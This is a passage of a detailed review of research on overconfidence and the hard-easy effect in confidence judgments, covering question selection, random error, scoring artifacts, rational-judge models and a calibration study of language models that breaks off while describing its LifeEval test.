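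The representative samples also show a hard-easy effect. On the line that Juslin and colleagues fitted to them, the overconfidence score is +12 points for questions that people get right half the time and −14 for questions that everyone gets right. For selected samples, the scores are +20 and −17. Choosing questions at random makes the effect smaller but doesn't eliminate it, contrary to what Gigerenzer and colleagues predicted. Juslin and colleagues attribute most of the remaining effect to random error and the way researchers score confidence.

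Brenner and colleagues had already seen the same pattern in about 25 sets of randomly drawn questions that Juslin and two coauthors summarized in 1995. People were well calibrated on average across all the sets. But they were overconfident, by an average of 7 points, on all five sets where accuracy was 65% or lower, and underconfident, by an average of 5 points, on all four where it was above 78%. In Griffin and Tversky's states experiment, mean confidence about population was 75%, 7 points above accuracy.

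Klayman, Soll and colleagues (1999) reported a different result in *Overconfidence: It Depends on How, What, and Whom You Ask*. They used methods designed to separate real miscalibration from statistical effects, and found that over- and underconfidence varied with the domain of the questions but not with their difficulty. This fits the idea that people are well calibrated where their cues work as expected and badly calibrated where they don't, even if the questions are equally hard.

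### Which domain should the questions come from?

Drawing questions at random requires a domain to draw them from, and Brenner and colleagues object that it is unclear what would count as a meaningful domain of knowledge. They suggest studying predictions about real events instead, where experimenters don't have to choose questions. They cite overconfidence in physicians' predictions of pneumonia and economists' forecasts of recession. These examples show that overconfidence can occur without trick questions, but not how common it is, since Brenner and colleagues picked studies that had found it.

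Hoffrage, one of the three researchers behind the city experiments, later found that the choice of domain matters even for German cities. In *Which World Should Be Represented in Representative Design?*, he and Hertwig recalculated the validity of the soccer cue for cities of different sizes. It was 90% among the 65 cities with more than 100,000 inhabitants, 82% among those with more than 150,000, and 65% among the 16 with more than 300,000. The cue is good for telling large cities from smaller ones but poor for ranking the largest. Hoffrage and Hertwig say the researchers did not know this when they designed the original experiments.

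They also describe an experiment in which Austrian students compared the populations of US cities. Ten students saw random pairs of cities with more than 200,000 inhabitants. They were 70.7% confident and got 72.3% right, for an overconfidence score of −1.6 points. Another ten saw random pairs of cities with more than 400,000 inhabitants. They were more confident, at 73.6%, but got only 61.5% right, for a score of +12.1. These groups are small, but there was a similar difference among four more groups of ten, for whom the experimenter controlled the mix of familiar and unfamiliar names.

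One cue the students could use was whether they had heard of a city. Choosing a city they recognized over one they didn't would have been right 77% of the time in the wider domain and 69% among the largest cities. The students recognized a greater share of the largest cities, which may have made them more confident where recognition was less reliable.

Gigerenzer and colleagues can explain this result by saying the students had learned how well their cues work across US cities in general, not just the largest. But they then have to specify in advance which domain people's confidence is calibrated to, which they had listed as an open problem. Anyone who asks these students only about the largest cities should still expect overconfidence on every new random draw, even if nobody picks the questions to mislead them.

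## The view that random error and scoring produce the effect

People don't always report the same confidence when they feel equally sure. Some psychologists argue that this random variation, combined with the usual way of scoring confidence, can produce a hard-easy effect even when people's beliefs are perfectly calibrated and the questions are a fair sample.

### Sorting the same answers in two ways

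By the early 1990s, two groups of experiments seemed to contradict each other. In one, which includes the coin experiments, researchers worked out the correct probability for each problem and found that people's judgments stayed too close to 50%. In the other, researchers grouped answers by stated confidence and found that when people were highly confident, they were right less often than their confidence implied. In *Simultaneous Overconfidence and Underconfidence* (1994), Erev, Wallsten and Budescu reanalyzed three studies and found that the same data could give either result, depending on the method of analysis. They then reproduced both results with a model in which each reported number is a true judgment plus random error.

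A made-up example shows how this can happen. A judge answers 200 questions and has a 60% chance of being right on each question in one half and a 90% chance on each in the other. The judge knows which half each question belongs to and reports either 60% or 90%, but one report in five is the wrong number.

| How the answers are grouped | Group | Mean confidence | Proportion correct | Overconfidence score (points) |
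|---|---|---|---|---|
| By true probability | 60% chance of being right | 66% | 60% | +6 |
| By true probability | 90% chance of being right | 84% | 90% | −6 |
| By stated confidence | Rated 60% | 60% | 66% | −6 |
| By stated confidence | Rated 90% | 90% | 84% | +6 |

Of the 100 questions that deserve 90%, the judge rates 20 at 60%, so mean confidence on them is 84%. Of the 100 answers rated 90%, 20 deserve 60%, so only 84% of them are right. Over all 200 answers, mean confidence and accuracy are both 75%.

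The answers show a hard-easy effect when we group them by true probability. When we group them by stated confidence, the judge is overconfident at the top of the scale and underconfident at the bottom. Research on the hard-easy effect sorts sets of questions by the proportion people get right, which is close to grouping by true probability, whereas a company with a confidence threshold groups answers by stated confidence.

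The underconfidence on the easy questions depends on the scale's upper limit. This judge can't report more than 90%, so every error on an easy question lowers confidence. If errors raised confidence as often as they lowered it, the reports for these questions would still average 90%.

### Errors at the ends of the scale

Juslin and colleagues distinguish several ways error can produce a hard-easy effect, including one they call the scale-end effect. In a two-choice task, nobody can report less than 50% or more than 100%. Suppose a person's reports vary by 10 points in either direction. When they are guessing, a report that would have been 40% becomes 50%, while a report of 60% is unchanged, so the average is 55%. When they are certain, their reports are 90% and 100%, so the average is 95%. In the middle of the scale, the errors cancel out.

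Response error makes people look overconfident on questions where they are guessing and underconfident on questions they know. The switch from one to the other happens near the middle of the scale, which is 75% in the standard experiment and would be 50% on a scale from 0 to 100%.

The strength of a hard-easy effect can be expressed as a slope, the change in the overconfidence score for each one-point rise in the percentage correct. The slope is 0 for a perfectly calibrated judge with no response error and −1 for a judge who spreads reports evenly over the scale regardless of the questions. Juslin and colleagues expected real people's slopes to fall between these values.

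To estimate the size of the error, they fitted a model to almost 40,000 responses from their own lab. The model assumes that people's beliefs are perfectly calibrated, adds a random error from a bell curve, and moves any result outside the scale to the nearest end. The best-fitting error had a variance of .02, or a standard deviation of about 14 points. With only this number adjusted, the model matched people's calibration and the distribution of their responses very closely. An error of this size would by itself produce a slope of −.22, with overconfidence of +6 points on questions that people get right half the time and −6 on questions they always get right.

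Asking more questions doesn't remove the scale-end effect, because errors that can go only one way don't average out. Someone with this much response error will report about 56% on average whenever they guess. The effect is an artifact only in the sense that the person's private belief is correct.

### Luck that counts twice

In the standard analysis, researchers use the proportion correct to measure difficulty and also subtract it from mean confidence to get the overconfidence score. So if people are unlucky on a test, the test looks harder and they look more overconfident. Juslin and colleagues call this linear dependency.

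They illustrate it with four sets of results in which mean confidence and the long-run success rate are both 75%. By chance, the observed success rates are 80%, 70%, 80% and 70%. The overconfidence scores are therefore −5, +5, −5 and +5 points, which gives a slope of −1 against the observed success rate even though there is no miscalibration.

Mean confidence also varies by chance, but usually less than accuracy does. One reason is that each answer counts as either 0 or 100% correct, while confidence on a two-choice question varies only between 50% and 100%. Another is that a random set of city pairs may include unusually many exceptions to the soccer cue, which lowers accuracy but leaves confidence unchanged.

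As a check, Juslin and colleagues sorted the 95 selected and 35 representative samples from their review by mean confidence instead of accuracy. With this sorting, bad luck on a test still raises the overconfidence score but no longer affects which tests count as hard. Overconfidence did not reliably rise or fall with mean confidence in either group. Scores for the representative samples were scattered around zero at every level of confidence, while people were overconfident by a fairly constant amount on the selected samples.

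This is good evidence that people's average confidence in a set of questions is a reasonable guide to their accuracy when the questions are representative. It is weaker evidence against the hard-easy effect, because mean confidence had a standard deviation of only 4 points across samples, which leaves little range in which to detect a slope. If people report similar confidence on hard and easy sets, sorting the sets by confidence mixes hard ones with easy ones. If a judge always said 75%, there would be no slope to measure.

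### Regression from noise and from real differences

Regression to the mean occurs whenever two measures are imperfectly correlated. If researchers select the topics on which people are least accurate, their confidence on those topics will usually be less extreme than their accuracy. Juslin and colleagues distinguish two versions of this effect.

Measurement regression comes from chance errors in confidence and accuracy, including response error and luck on a finite test. Population regression would remain even if researchers could measure each topic's mean confidence and accuracy exactly. For example, people may feel fairly sure when they compare voting rates in US states but do little better than chance. If so, they will be overconfident on the next thousand pairs of states too.

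| Source of the slope | What causes it | What happens with many more questions per set |
|---|---|---|
| Scale ends | Random error in reports that can go only one way | It remains |
| Linear dependency | Luck in the proportion correct | It shrinks toward zero |
| Population regression | An imperfect match between long-run confidence and long-run accuracy | It remains |

Juslin and colleagues allow for population regression as a "more genuine" effect because it would recur if the study were repeated. They doubt that biased thinking is the cause. They ask whether people who are overconfident because they search memory for evidence that supports their answer start searching for evidence against it once a task gets easier than 75% correct.

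That is a fair challenge to a theory in which people always favor their own answer, but it is weaker against the other accounts of insensitivity to difficulty. A judge who ignores the alternative, or who uses fixed cut-offs, will be overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones while using the same method for both.

### How much of the effect remains after correction?

Juslin and colleagues estimated how much of the effect these artifacts explain, using the 17 representative samples from their own laboratory. They corrected for scale-end effects by removing the slope that their error model predicted. For linear dependency, they used a method from Klayman and colleagues that splits each set of questions into two parts and measures the proportion correct on one and the overconfidence score on the other. This way, bad luck that makes a topic look hard in the first part can't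 also make people look overconfident in the second. Juslin and colleagues then swapped the parts and repeated the calculation, which gave them 34 data points.

| Correction | Slope | 95% interval | Share of variation in the score explained by accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −.63 | −.94 to −.32 | 51% |
| Scale-end effects | −.41 | −.72 to −.10 | 31% |
| Linear dependency | −.42 | −.69 to −.15 | 23% |
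| Both | −.20 | −.47 to +.07 | 6% |

With both corrections, the predicted overconfidence score is +3 points on questions people get right half the time and −6 on questions they always get right. Klayman and colleagues had applied their method to eight topics and also found no significant hard-easy effect after the correction.

Juslin and colleagues warn that combining corrections is risky, since each relies on assumptions that are hard to check and the errors may add up. The interval for the final slope is also wide enough to include both zero and −.47, which isn't far from the uncorrected slope of −.53 for all 35 representative samples. The 34 data points come from only 17 samples and are not independent, so the true uncertainty may be greater. Juslin and colleagues nonetheless write that their results, if correct, refute Griffin and Tversky's theory of strength and weight. The evidence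 is too weak to refute the theory, and the theory's best support comes from coin problems, not general knowledge.

Each correction may also remove some of the real effect. The error model assumes that people's underlying beliefs are calibrated, so it treats any bias as random error. Merkle reports that the same model can produce judgments like those of people who use fixed cut-offs or give the alternative too little weight. In earlier work, Merkle, Sieck and Van Zandt argued that the error estimates of Juslin and colleagues probably include systematic bias. Olsson, Juslin and Winman (2008) replied in *The role of random error in confidence judgment*. According to Merkle, both sides discuss how surprisingly large the estimated error is.

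The split-half method has a different problem. It flattens the slope even if the hard-easy effect is real, because half a test measures difficulty less precisely than a whole one. Some topics count as hard only because people were unlucky on one half, and overconfidence on those topics is then ordinary on the other half. This report's own calculation, from slopes of −.63 before the correction and −.42 after it, puts the real slope at about −.57. It assumes that halving the questions doubles the variance of the chance error and that the errors in the two halves are independent, and the wide intervals make it only a rough guide. The result suggests that luck explains less of the effect in these 17 samples than the drop from −.63 to −.42 implies. Scale-end effects may account for part of the −.57, because the calculation doesn't remove them.

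Juslin and colleagues also propose a stricter test for biased thinking, that overconfidence should appear at most levels of accuracy and not just on hard questions. They found no study with representative questions, accuracy above 75% and significant overconfidence. This is strong evidence against a general tendency to be overconfident about general knowledge. It isn't evidence against insensitivity to difficulty, because that predicts underconfidence on easy questions.

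### Why perfect and useless judges both show the effect

Merkle asked what has to be true for a hard-easy effect to appear at all. Let *d* be the proportion correct on a test and *f* the mean confidence, so that the overconfidence score is *f* − *d*. Across a series of tests, a hard-easy effect means that *d* and *f* − *d* have a negative covariance, or in other words that the score tends to be below average when accuracy is above average. The covariance is:

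cov(d, f − d) = cov(d, f) − var(d)

Here var is the variance. The first term, cov(d, f), equals the correlation between accuracy and confidence (corr) multiplied by their two standard deviations (sd, the square root of the variance). Both terms therefore contain sd(d), and taking it out gives:

cov(d, f − d) = sd(d) × [sd(f) × corr(d, f) − sd(d)]

Since sd(d) is positive whenever accuracy varies, the sign depends on the bracketed term. A hard-easy effect appears if and only if sd(f) × corr(d, f) is smaller than sd(d). A correlation can't be greater than 1, so the effect must appear if mean confidence varies less across tests than accuracy does.

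Dividing the covariance by var(d) gives the slope:

slope = corr(d, f) × sd(f)/sd(d) − 1

In the 95 selected samples that Juslin and colleagues reviewed, the standard deviation was 4 points for mean confidence and 8 points for accuracy. Even if the two had been perfectly correlated, the slope would have been −.5.

*Overconfidence over the lifespan* describes the effect as occurring whenever the correlation between people's performance and their estimates of it is below 1. Merkle's formula shows that a correlation below 1 isn't quite enough. If the standard deviation were 20 points for confidence and 10 for accuracy, and the correlation were .8, the slope of overconfidence on accuracy would be +.6, and people would be most overconfident on the easiest tests. In practice, confidence rarely varies that much.

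A judge whose confidence has nothing to do with the questions always shows the hard-easy effect. The correlation between confidence and accuracy is then zero, so the slope of overconfidence on accuracy is −1. Merkle gives the example of the occasional undergraduate who finishes a 45-minute experiment in 3 minutes.

Even a perfectly calibrated judge shows the hard-easy effect because of luck. Suppose someone takes several tests of 50 questions, has a 75% chance of being right on every question, and always reports 75% confidence. They will get about 37 or 38 right on average, but 34 on one test and 41 on another would not be unusual. The test with 34 right (68%) looks hard and gives an overconfidence score of +7 points, while the one with 41 right (82%) looks easy and gives −7.

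Most people are between these extremes, and Merkle uses the error model to represent them. Let *t* be the true probability that an answer is right, and suppose that the judge reports *t* plus a random error with variance σ². If every test draws its questions from the same mix of difficulties, the variances for a test of *n* questions are:

var(d) = [mean of t(1 − t) + var(t)] / n

var(f) = [σ² + var(t)] / n

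Accuracy therefore varies more than confidence whenever σ² is smaller than the mean of t(1 − t). If the true probabilities are spread evenly between 50% and 100%, this mean is .167. Estimates of σ² range from .015 to .03, so the condition holds. It also holds if many probabilities are close to 50% or 100%, which makes the mean .145. Merkle simulated 353,495 sets of results, each with 1,000 tests of 50 questions, and found a hard-easy effect in all but 146. The exceptions came from tests on which the judge was nearly certain of the answers.

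Merkle concludes that the effect is not evidence of how good a judge is or how people form confidence. Merkle also weakens one argument for the view that the choice of questions produces the effect. Gigerenzer and colleagues had cited experiments in which people were more overconfident on the easier of two tests, but Merkle replies that two tests are too few to establish a trend. A series of tests can show a clear hard-easy effect overall even if some pairs of tests within it show the opposite.

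### When luck stops mattering

Merkle's argument about the perfect judge assumes that every test is drawn from the same mix of difficulties. The tests then differ in accuracy only because of which questions were drawn and how lucky the judge was, and with unlimited questions those differences would disappear. Merkle calls the shared mix a simplifying assumption that could be relaxed. In practice, people often compare sets that really differ in difficulty, such as routine bug fixes and frontier tasks.

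The following calculation is this report's own, not Merkle's. A perfectly calibrated judge answers many sets of *n* questions, and the true accuracy on these sets has a standard deviation of 15 points. The judge's mean confidence on each set equals the true accuracy, so only luck separates confidence from the observed proportion correct. With Merkle's value of .167 for the mean of t(1 − t), the variance of this luck is .167/n, and the slope is:

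slope = −(.167/n) / (.15² + .167/n)

The table also gives the slope for sets that are more alike, with a standard deviation of 5 points.

| Questions per set | Slope if true accuracy varies by 15 points | Slope if true accuracy varies by 5 points |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | −.43 | −.87 |
| 50 | −.13 | −.57 |
| 200 | −.04 | −.25 |
| 1,000 | −.007 | −.06 |

With 50 questions per set and a spread of 15 points, a perfect judge's overconfidence score will be about 4 points higher on sets with 60% correct than on sets with 90% correct. With 1,000 questions per set, the difference is about 0.2 points. For the useless judge, whose slope is −1, the difference is 30 points regardless of the number of questions.

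The size of the effect, but not its mere presence, can therefore distinguish a good judge from a bad one. Luck could produce a slope of −.5 on short tests of similar difficulty, but not on sets of 1,000 questions with very different success rates. Scale-end effects or population regression could still produce it there, since adding questions removes neither.

### Separating bias from random error

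Random error can cause some overconfidence without causing all of it. To check how much it explains, Budescu, Wallsten and Au (1997) model a perfectly calibrated judge with random error, predict how much overconfidence should appear, and compare the prediction with people's actual overconfidence. In the example with 200 answers, the error alone implies that answers rated 90% will be right 84% of the time. If they were right only 75% of the time, error would account for 6 points of the 15-point gap, and the other 9 would need another explanation.

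To use a method like this, researchers need an estimate of the error that doesn't already assume people are calibrated. They can get one by asking the same questions twice and measuring how much the reports change. These changes indicate random error, because a bias present both times wouldn't change the reports.

Budescu and colleagues applied their method to a new study and found clear overconfidence beyond what random error predicted. Two of them, Budescu and Wallsten, had worked with Erev on the 1994 paper showing that error can create apparent overconfidence. However, Juslin and colleagues list the new study among those that used difficult questions. It shows that random error isn't a complete explanation on such questions, but not whether the remaining overconfidence comes from biased thinking or from cues that happen to work badly there.

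Researchers can also collect so many judgments from each person that random error averages out. In *Individual differences in the perception of probability*, Khaw, Stevens and Woodford (2021) analyzed data from 11 people who watched red and green rings come out of a virtual box and repeatedly estimated the chance of drawing a green one. The proportion of green rings changed from time to time without warning. Each person saw 10,000 draws, and the researchers calculated the best possible estimate after each draw.

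The group's median estimate was close to the true probability, but some people's estimates were consistently too close to 50% and others' too extreme. A model that gave each person their own biases fitted the data much better than one with random error alone, even after a penalty for its extra complexity. These people were estimating a frequency, not rating their own answers, so the results don't measure the hard-easy effect directly. They do show that a group can be well calibrated overall even when its members have lasting biases.

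Later work by supporters of the error view makes more limited claims. Olsson argues in *Measuring overconfidence* (2014) that regression and other artifacts can explain many cases of apparent overconfidence, including some in studies that business researchers cite to explain failed start-ups. Marchiori, Di Guida and Erev (2015) propose that two sources of error could produce the overconfidence and the excessive caution that Erev and colleagues had found in the same data.

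Other critics object to treating error as a reason to dismiss overconfidence. Brenner (2000) challenged Erev and colleagues in *Should observed overconfidence be dismissed as a statistical artifact?* Harvey had already complained that people who describe overconfidence as a regression effect seem to mean something quite different from what cognitive psychologists set out to explain. Psychologists wanted to know why people's stated confidence is higher than their accuracy. In the error models, a judge has no real bias if an unseen true judgment is calibrated, even when the stated numbers are too high.

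The better definition depends on what someone wants to know. A psychologist studying reasoning has good reason to separate a faulty belief from a noisy report of a sound one. But someone who relies on the report can't see the belief behind it. In the example with 200 answers, someone who accepts every answer rated 90% will accept 16 errors per hundred instead of the expected 10, even though the judge knew exactly how hard each question was.

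## The view that a rational judge would show the effect

Unlike the judge in that example, most people don't know how hard a test is until they see their score. Some researchers argue that someone who reasons well from this limited information will be overconfident on hard tests and underconfident on easy ones. On this view the miscalibration is real, because the person's belief is inaccurate and not just their report of it, but it isn't a sign of irrationality.

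### Combining an expectation with an impression

Moore and Healy set out a version of this argument in *The Trouble With Overconfidence* (2008). After a test, people have two sources of information about their score. One is a prior, meaning the score they expected before they saw the questions. The other is a noisy signal, their impression of how the test went. If both uncertainties follow bell curves, Bayes' rule combines the two in a weighted average:

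estimate = (1 − w) × prior + w × signal

The weight *w* lies between 0 and 1. It is larger when the impression is more reliable and when the person expects scores to vary more from test to test.

Suppose someone expects to get 70% right, and *w* is .6. If their impressions are accurate on average, a hard test with a true score of 40% leads to an average estimate of .4 × 70 + .6 × 40 = 52%, which is 12 points too high. An easy test with a true score of 95% leads to an average estimate of 85%, which is 10 points too low. Estimates switch from too high to too low at the person's prior of 70%, which need not be the middle of the scale.

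Relying partly on the prior makes sense because extreme impressions are often partly mistaken. A student who leaves an exam feeling that every answer was right should suspect a trick question.

These estimates can even be perfectly calibrated. Suppose half of all tests are hard, with a true score of 50%, and half are easy, with a true score of 90%. After taking a test, a person can tell with 80% accuracy which kind it was. When a test seems hard, the best estimate is .8 × 50 + .2 × 90 = 58%, and when it seems easy, the best estimate is 82%. The tests this person estimates at 58% do average 58%. But a fifth of the hard tests seem easy, so the average estimate on hard tests is 63%, 13 points too high. On easy tests it is 77%, 13 points too low.

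Unlike the noisy judge with 200 answers, this judge is calibrated at both levels of stated confidence if the prior matches the real mix of tests. People don't fit that description exactly, since students were overconfident when they were certain, even on the German city questions.

In perception experiments, too, the experimenter knows how hard each trial is and the participant has to infer it. Drugowitsch, Moreno-Bote and Pouget (2014), in *Relation between Belief and Performance in Perceptual Decision Making*, show mathematically that even someone with a correct model of the task will have beliefs that don't match their accuracy when trials are grouped by difficulty. Khalvati, Kiani and Rao (2021), in *Bayesian inference with incomplete knowledge explains perceptual confidence*, studied data from two monkeys that judged which way a cloud of dots was moving. On half of the trials, the monkeys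 could take a small, certain reward instead of betting on their answer, and they did so more often when the motion was weak or brief. A Bayesian model of a judge who doesn't know the strength of the motion predicted the monkeys' behavior and reproduced the hard-easy effect. Sound inference could therefore produce the effect, but the monkeys may not have been using it.

### The quiz experiment

Moore and Healy tested their theory on 82 students, who each took 18 ten-question trivia quizzes, with an easy, a medium and a hard quiz on each of six topics. Before each quiz, the students gave the probability of getting each score from 0 to 10. They did this again after answering, before they saw the correct answers. They earned more money for better predictions.

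| Quizzes | Mean score out of 10 | Mean estimate after the quiz | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 8.86 | 8.64 | −0.22 |
| Medium | 5.92 | 5.93 | +0.01 |
| Hard | 0.71 | 1.50 | +0.79 |

Before the quizzes, the students expected to get 5.36 right, close to the 5.16 they averaged across the three levels. Afterward, their estimates moved most of the way from this expectation to their true scores, as the theory predicts. But a scale-end effect may account for some of the overestimation on hard quizzes, because students averaged less than one right answer on them and nobody can estimate a score below zero.

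Better evidence for the theory comes from how the students compared themselves with others. People know less about other people's scores than about their own, so their estimates for others should stay closer to the prior. On a hard quiz, people should overestimate their own score but overestimate everyone else's more, and conclude that they did worse than others. The students did this. Compared with a randomly chosen earlier participant, they underrated themselves by 1.36 points on hard quizzes and overrated themselves by 0.48 on easy ones. A general tendency to think too highly of oneself would not make them underrate themselves on hard quizzes.

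The theory doesn't explain all of the students' errors. Moore and Healy worked out the range of scores that each student was about 90% sure of, and found that it contained the true score only 73% of the time. The students were too sure of their estimates at every level of difficulty, and Moore and Healy acknowledge that their theory does little to explain why.

They also don't claim that people follow Bayes' rule exactly. The theory only requires an estimate between the prior and the impression, so it predicts the direction of the errors but not their size. Someone who gave their impression half the weight it deserved would show a larger hard-easy effect, and this would be a failure to respond to the evidence. The same ambiguity applies to language models. Michael and colleagues call regression to the mean the simplest explanation of the effect, but confidence can regress because a judge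 weighs the evidence correctly or because it gives the evidence too little weight.

### Being calibrated and being rational

*Being Rational and Being Wrong* (Dorst, 2023) makes a more general argument that doesn't depend on how people form their confidence. People are rational, in Dorst's sense, if their confidence matches what their evidence supports, which is different from being calibrated. Psychologists often draw conclusions about rationality from measurements of calibration, and Dorst argues that the research has not justified this step.

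Dorst's clearest example is an urn of misprinted coins, 60 with heads on both sides and 40 with tails on both sides. Someone will draw one coin and toss it ten times. The rational confidence in heads is 60% for each toss. If the coin has two heads, all ten tosses will land heads, and a person who said 60% will look underconfident by 40 points. If it has two tails, they will look overconfident by 60 points. So 60% is the right answer even though the person knows in advance that they will be miscalibrated.

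Dorst accepts that such cases are contrived and that miscalibration is often good evidence of irrationality. The paper sets out two conditions under which it is. Imagine that an observer looks at all the answers that a test taker, Calvin, rated at 80%. The first condition is Deference:

P(an answer is right | the average rational confidence in these answers is x) = x

The first condition, Deference, is that if the observer found out how confident Calvin ought to have been on average, they should adopt that confidence themselves. This fails if the observer knows something that Calvin doesn't, such as that Calvin learned geography from an outdated textbook. The second condition, Independence, is that once the observer knows this average, learning that some of the answers were right or wrong shouldn't change their confidence in the others. This fails for the urn, because an observer who sees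 the first toss then knows the other nine.

A numerical example in the paper shows how much depends on these conditions. Calvin is 80% confident in each of 50 answers, and an observer starts out thinking that the average rational confidence in them is equally likely to be any whole percentage from 60% to 99%. Dorst counts Calvin as substantially overconfident if that average is below 75%, so the observer's initial probability that Calvin is substantially overconfident is 37.5%. The observer then learns that 70% of the answers were right. If both conditions hold, this result raises the probability to 78%. If the observer instead knows that the test was tricky, so that answers deserving 80% confidence would be right only 70% of the time, the same result lowers the probability to 22%.

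Research on the hard-easy effect has this problem because it sorts tests by the proportion of correct answers, which Calvin didn't know when he gave his confidence. If he got every question wrong, none of the answers he was 80% confident in were right, however reasonable that confidence was. A score that is only somewhat lower than expected also tends to make his confidence look too high, but by less.

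Dorst also argues that a low score is not in itself evidence that Calvin was irrational. On a two-choice test, the score depends on which answers he picked, and someone whose confidence is too extreme will usually still pick the answer the evidence favors. This argument fits the standard experiment better than a model that writes its own answers, because Dorst leaves open how the theory applies to questions with more than two possible answers.

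### Predicting a rational person's errors

If rational people won't be calibrated on hard tests, researchers need to know how much miscalibration to expect. Dorst simulated a judge, Bianca, who predicts coin tosses and knows each coin's exact bias. The biases range evenly from 50% to 100%, and her confidence always equals the bias. Her confidence averaged 75% on tests where 75% of her predictions came true, 77% where 90% did, and 72.7% where 60% did. She was therefore underconfident by 13 points on the easy tests and overconfident by about 13 on the hard ones. As with Merkle's perfectly calibrated judge, much of this miscalibration comes from luck that she can't foresee.

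Dorst then recruited 200 US residents and gave each of them 20 random pairs from the 20 largest US cities, asking which city in each pair had more people. Dorst counted a pair as easy if more than 75% of the answers to it were right, and as hard if fewer were.

| Questions | Mean confidence | Proportion correct | Overconfidence score (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | 75.1% | 45.2% | +29.9 |
| Easy | 84.7% | 92.1% | −7.4 |
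| All | 79.8% | 68.0% | +11.8 |

Like the Austrian students' results on large US cities, this is a case of overconfidence on randomly drawn questions.

Dorst compared these results with those of simulated, perfectly rational judges who got the same proportion right. The real participants' accuracy rose less with confidence than the simulated judges' did. If the simulation is a good model of the test, the participants fell well short of perfect rationality, though by less than a comparison with perfect calibration would suggest.

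A second simulation added random error to the rational confidence, and its predictions were generally close to the data. But the best fit required an error with a standard deviation of 30 points, on a scale only 50 points wide. This was the largest value Dorst's preregistered plan allowed, so a larger error might have fitted better. A judge with this much error is rational only on average, and can be far off on any one question.

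The second simulation also rarely produced questions as hard as the real ones. In 8 million runs, only 183 had 51.5% or fewer correct, whereas the participants got 45.2% of the hard questions right. Many people probably shared the same misleading evidence, since independent bad luck is unlikely to explain a result below chance. San Jose is larger than Seattle, for instance, but anyone who judges by fame will probably pick Seattle.

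Dorst's third simulation allows for this by varying how misleading the evidence on a topic is from one test to the next. It fitted the data well with a random error of only 15 points. But Dorst only realized that this model suited the experiment after seeing the results, and cautions readers to discount the fit for that reason.

### Does this view excuse any miscalibration?

If researchers can always say afterward that the evidence was misleading, no result can count against people's rationality. Dorst answers that they should first model how they constructed the test, then simulate a rational judge taking it, and look for bias only in the difference between the simulation and real people. The city study did this for the first two simulations but not for the one Dorst favors. To test that one properly, someone would have to use one set of data to estimate how misleading the evidence is, then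 use that estimate to predict the results of another.

Rational models can fail such tests. Benoît and Dubra showed in 2011 that most findings that people rate themselves above average were consistent with Bayesian reasoning. But when Benoît, Dubra and Moore (2013) ran two experiments with easy quizzes, people rated themselves more highly than a rational population that understood the quizzes could.

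The Dunning–Kruger effect is the finding that people with the lowest scores overestimate themselves the most. In *A rational model of the Dunning–Kruger effect supports insensitivity to evidence* (2021), Jansen, Rafferty and Griffiths show that a rational judge's prior can produce this pattern even if everyone is equally good at telling which of their answers are right. They then gave about 3,500 people a grammar test and about 3,500 a logic test. Both sets of results better fitted a model in which low scorers are worse at judging their own answers. On the grammar test, the estimated chance of misjudging an answer fell from 45% at a score of zero to 35% at a perfect score.

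According to the University of Bath's *New research turns the Dunning-Kruger effect on its head*, Chris Dawson and David de Meza argue that luck in the test scores creates the pattern of overconfidence among low scorers, much as linear dependency can create a hard-easy effect. After correcting for luck, they found that the most able people were the most overconfident. This doesn't prove the purely rational account right, since they still found overconfidence.

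Philosophers can also challenge Deference. Some think two people with the same evidence can rationally reach different conclusions. If so, the observer may have good reason not to adopt the confidence that is rational for Calvin. Dorst lists this as an open problem, along with what happens when people are rationally unsure how confident they should be.

Another objection is that explaining an error doesn't make it rational. In one essay, Dorst and Mandelkern suggest that people's 90% ranges for unknown quantities are too narrow because people prefer an informative guess to a wide range that is almost certain to be right. A reader replied that if people understand the task, can do it well and have a reason to, then failing to do so is irrational whatever the cause. Dorst conceded that the failure could be irrational in that case, but argued that a habit that works well in everyday life may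 not be worth changing for an experimenter's small reward.

### What a user of the number should conclude

Dorst doesn't deny that errors in a confidence figure harm the people who rely on it, even if the judge was rational. Dorst calls calibration scores a great guide to how wrong past judgments were, and so to improving future ones, but a flawed guide to how rational those judgments were.

The judge in the example with a 70% prior could do better after learning that tests of a certain kind have an average score of 40%, if the judge can recognize such a test before taking it. The prior for that test should then be 40%, which lowers the average estimate from 52% to 40%. A judge who knows this record and still starts from 70% is ignoring evidence, and is no longer rational in Dorst's sense.

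Feedback alone may not be enough to correct errors in people's estimates. Moore and Healy's students learned their score after each of the 18 quizzes, but the errors in their estimates showed no steady decline. The quizzes came in a shuffled order, and the students did not know beforehand whether the next one would be hard.

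## Does the effect remain in language models when the artifacts are removed?

Moore and Healy's students had to work out how hard each quiz was. Moore later helped design a test for language models in which every question states how precise the answer has to be. Government life tables supply the exact chance that the answer is right, so luck can't affect the score. The test is part of the study in which Michael and colleagues found a hard-easy effect in eleven models. Those models date from 2024 and 2025 and are well behind current ones, but the design deals with more of the artifacts than the later studies do.

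### Six sets of questions

Michael and colleagues preregistered the study and gave the eleven models six sets of questions. They report an overall mean confidence of 88% and accuracy of 79%. The table shows the results for each set, averaged across the models.

| Question set | Task | Mean confidence | Accuracy | Overconfidence score (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HaluEval | Judging supplied answers | 69% | 52% | +17 |
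| LifeEval | Predicting age at death | 61% | 53% | +7 |
| LSAT-AR | Law-school logic puzzles | 84% | 59% | +25 |
| BoolQ | True-or-false trivia | 92% | 82% | +10 |
| SAT-EN | Questions on a passage | 82% | 94% | −12 |
| SciQ | Science trivia | 91% | 96% | −5 |

If each set counts equally, mean confidence is 80% and mean accuracy is 73%, but the overall gap depends on the mix of questions.

The models were overconfident on the four sets with the lowest accuracy and underconfident on the other two. That is the hard-easy pattern, but these sets differ in much more than difficulty. In HaluEval, the models estimate the chance that a supplied answer is right, and the prompt describes that answer as their own. The 52% is the share of supplied answers that are true, so it doesn't measure how hard the models found the task. On SAT-EN and SciQ, the models had to divide 100% among four options, so a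 model that leaves a few percentage points on each wrong option will look underconfident wherever it is nearly always right.

The logic puzzles allow a cleaner comparison, because the same 86 questions were easy for some models and hard for others. Four models got 95% to 97% right, and their overconfidence scores ranged from −15 to +4 points. The other seven got 29% to 45% right but were 64% to 90% confident, which gave them scores of +26 to +55 points. The choice of questions can't explain this difference, since all the models answered the same ones. Still, the weaker models may be worse at estimating their own accuracy, so the comparison doesn't show how any one model's confidence changes when questions get harder.

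### How LifeEval works

A typical LifeEval question describes an American man who has lived to at least 25. The model guesses his age at death, then gives the chance that this guess is within 5 years of the truth. The 808 questions vary in the person's sex, the age already reached, and the margin (1, 5, 10 or 20 years).

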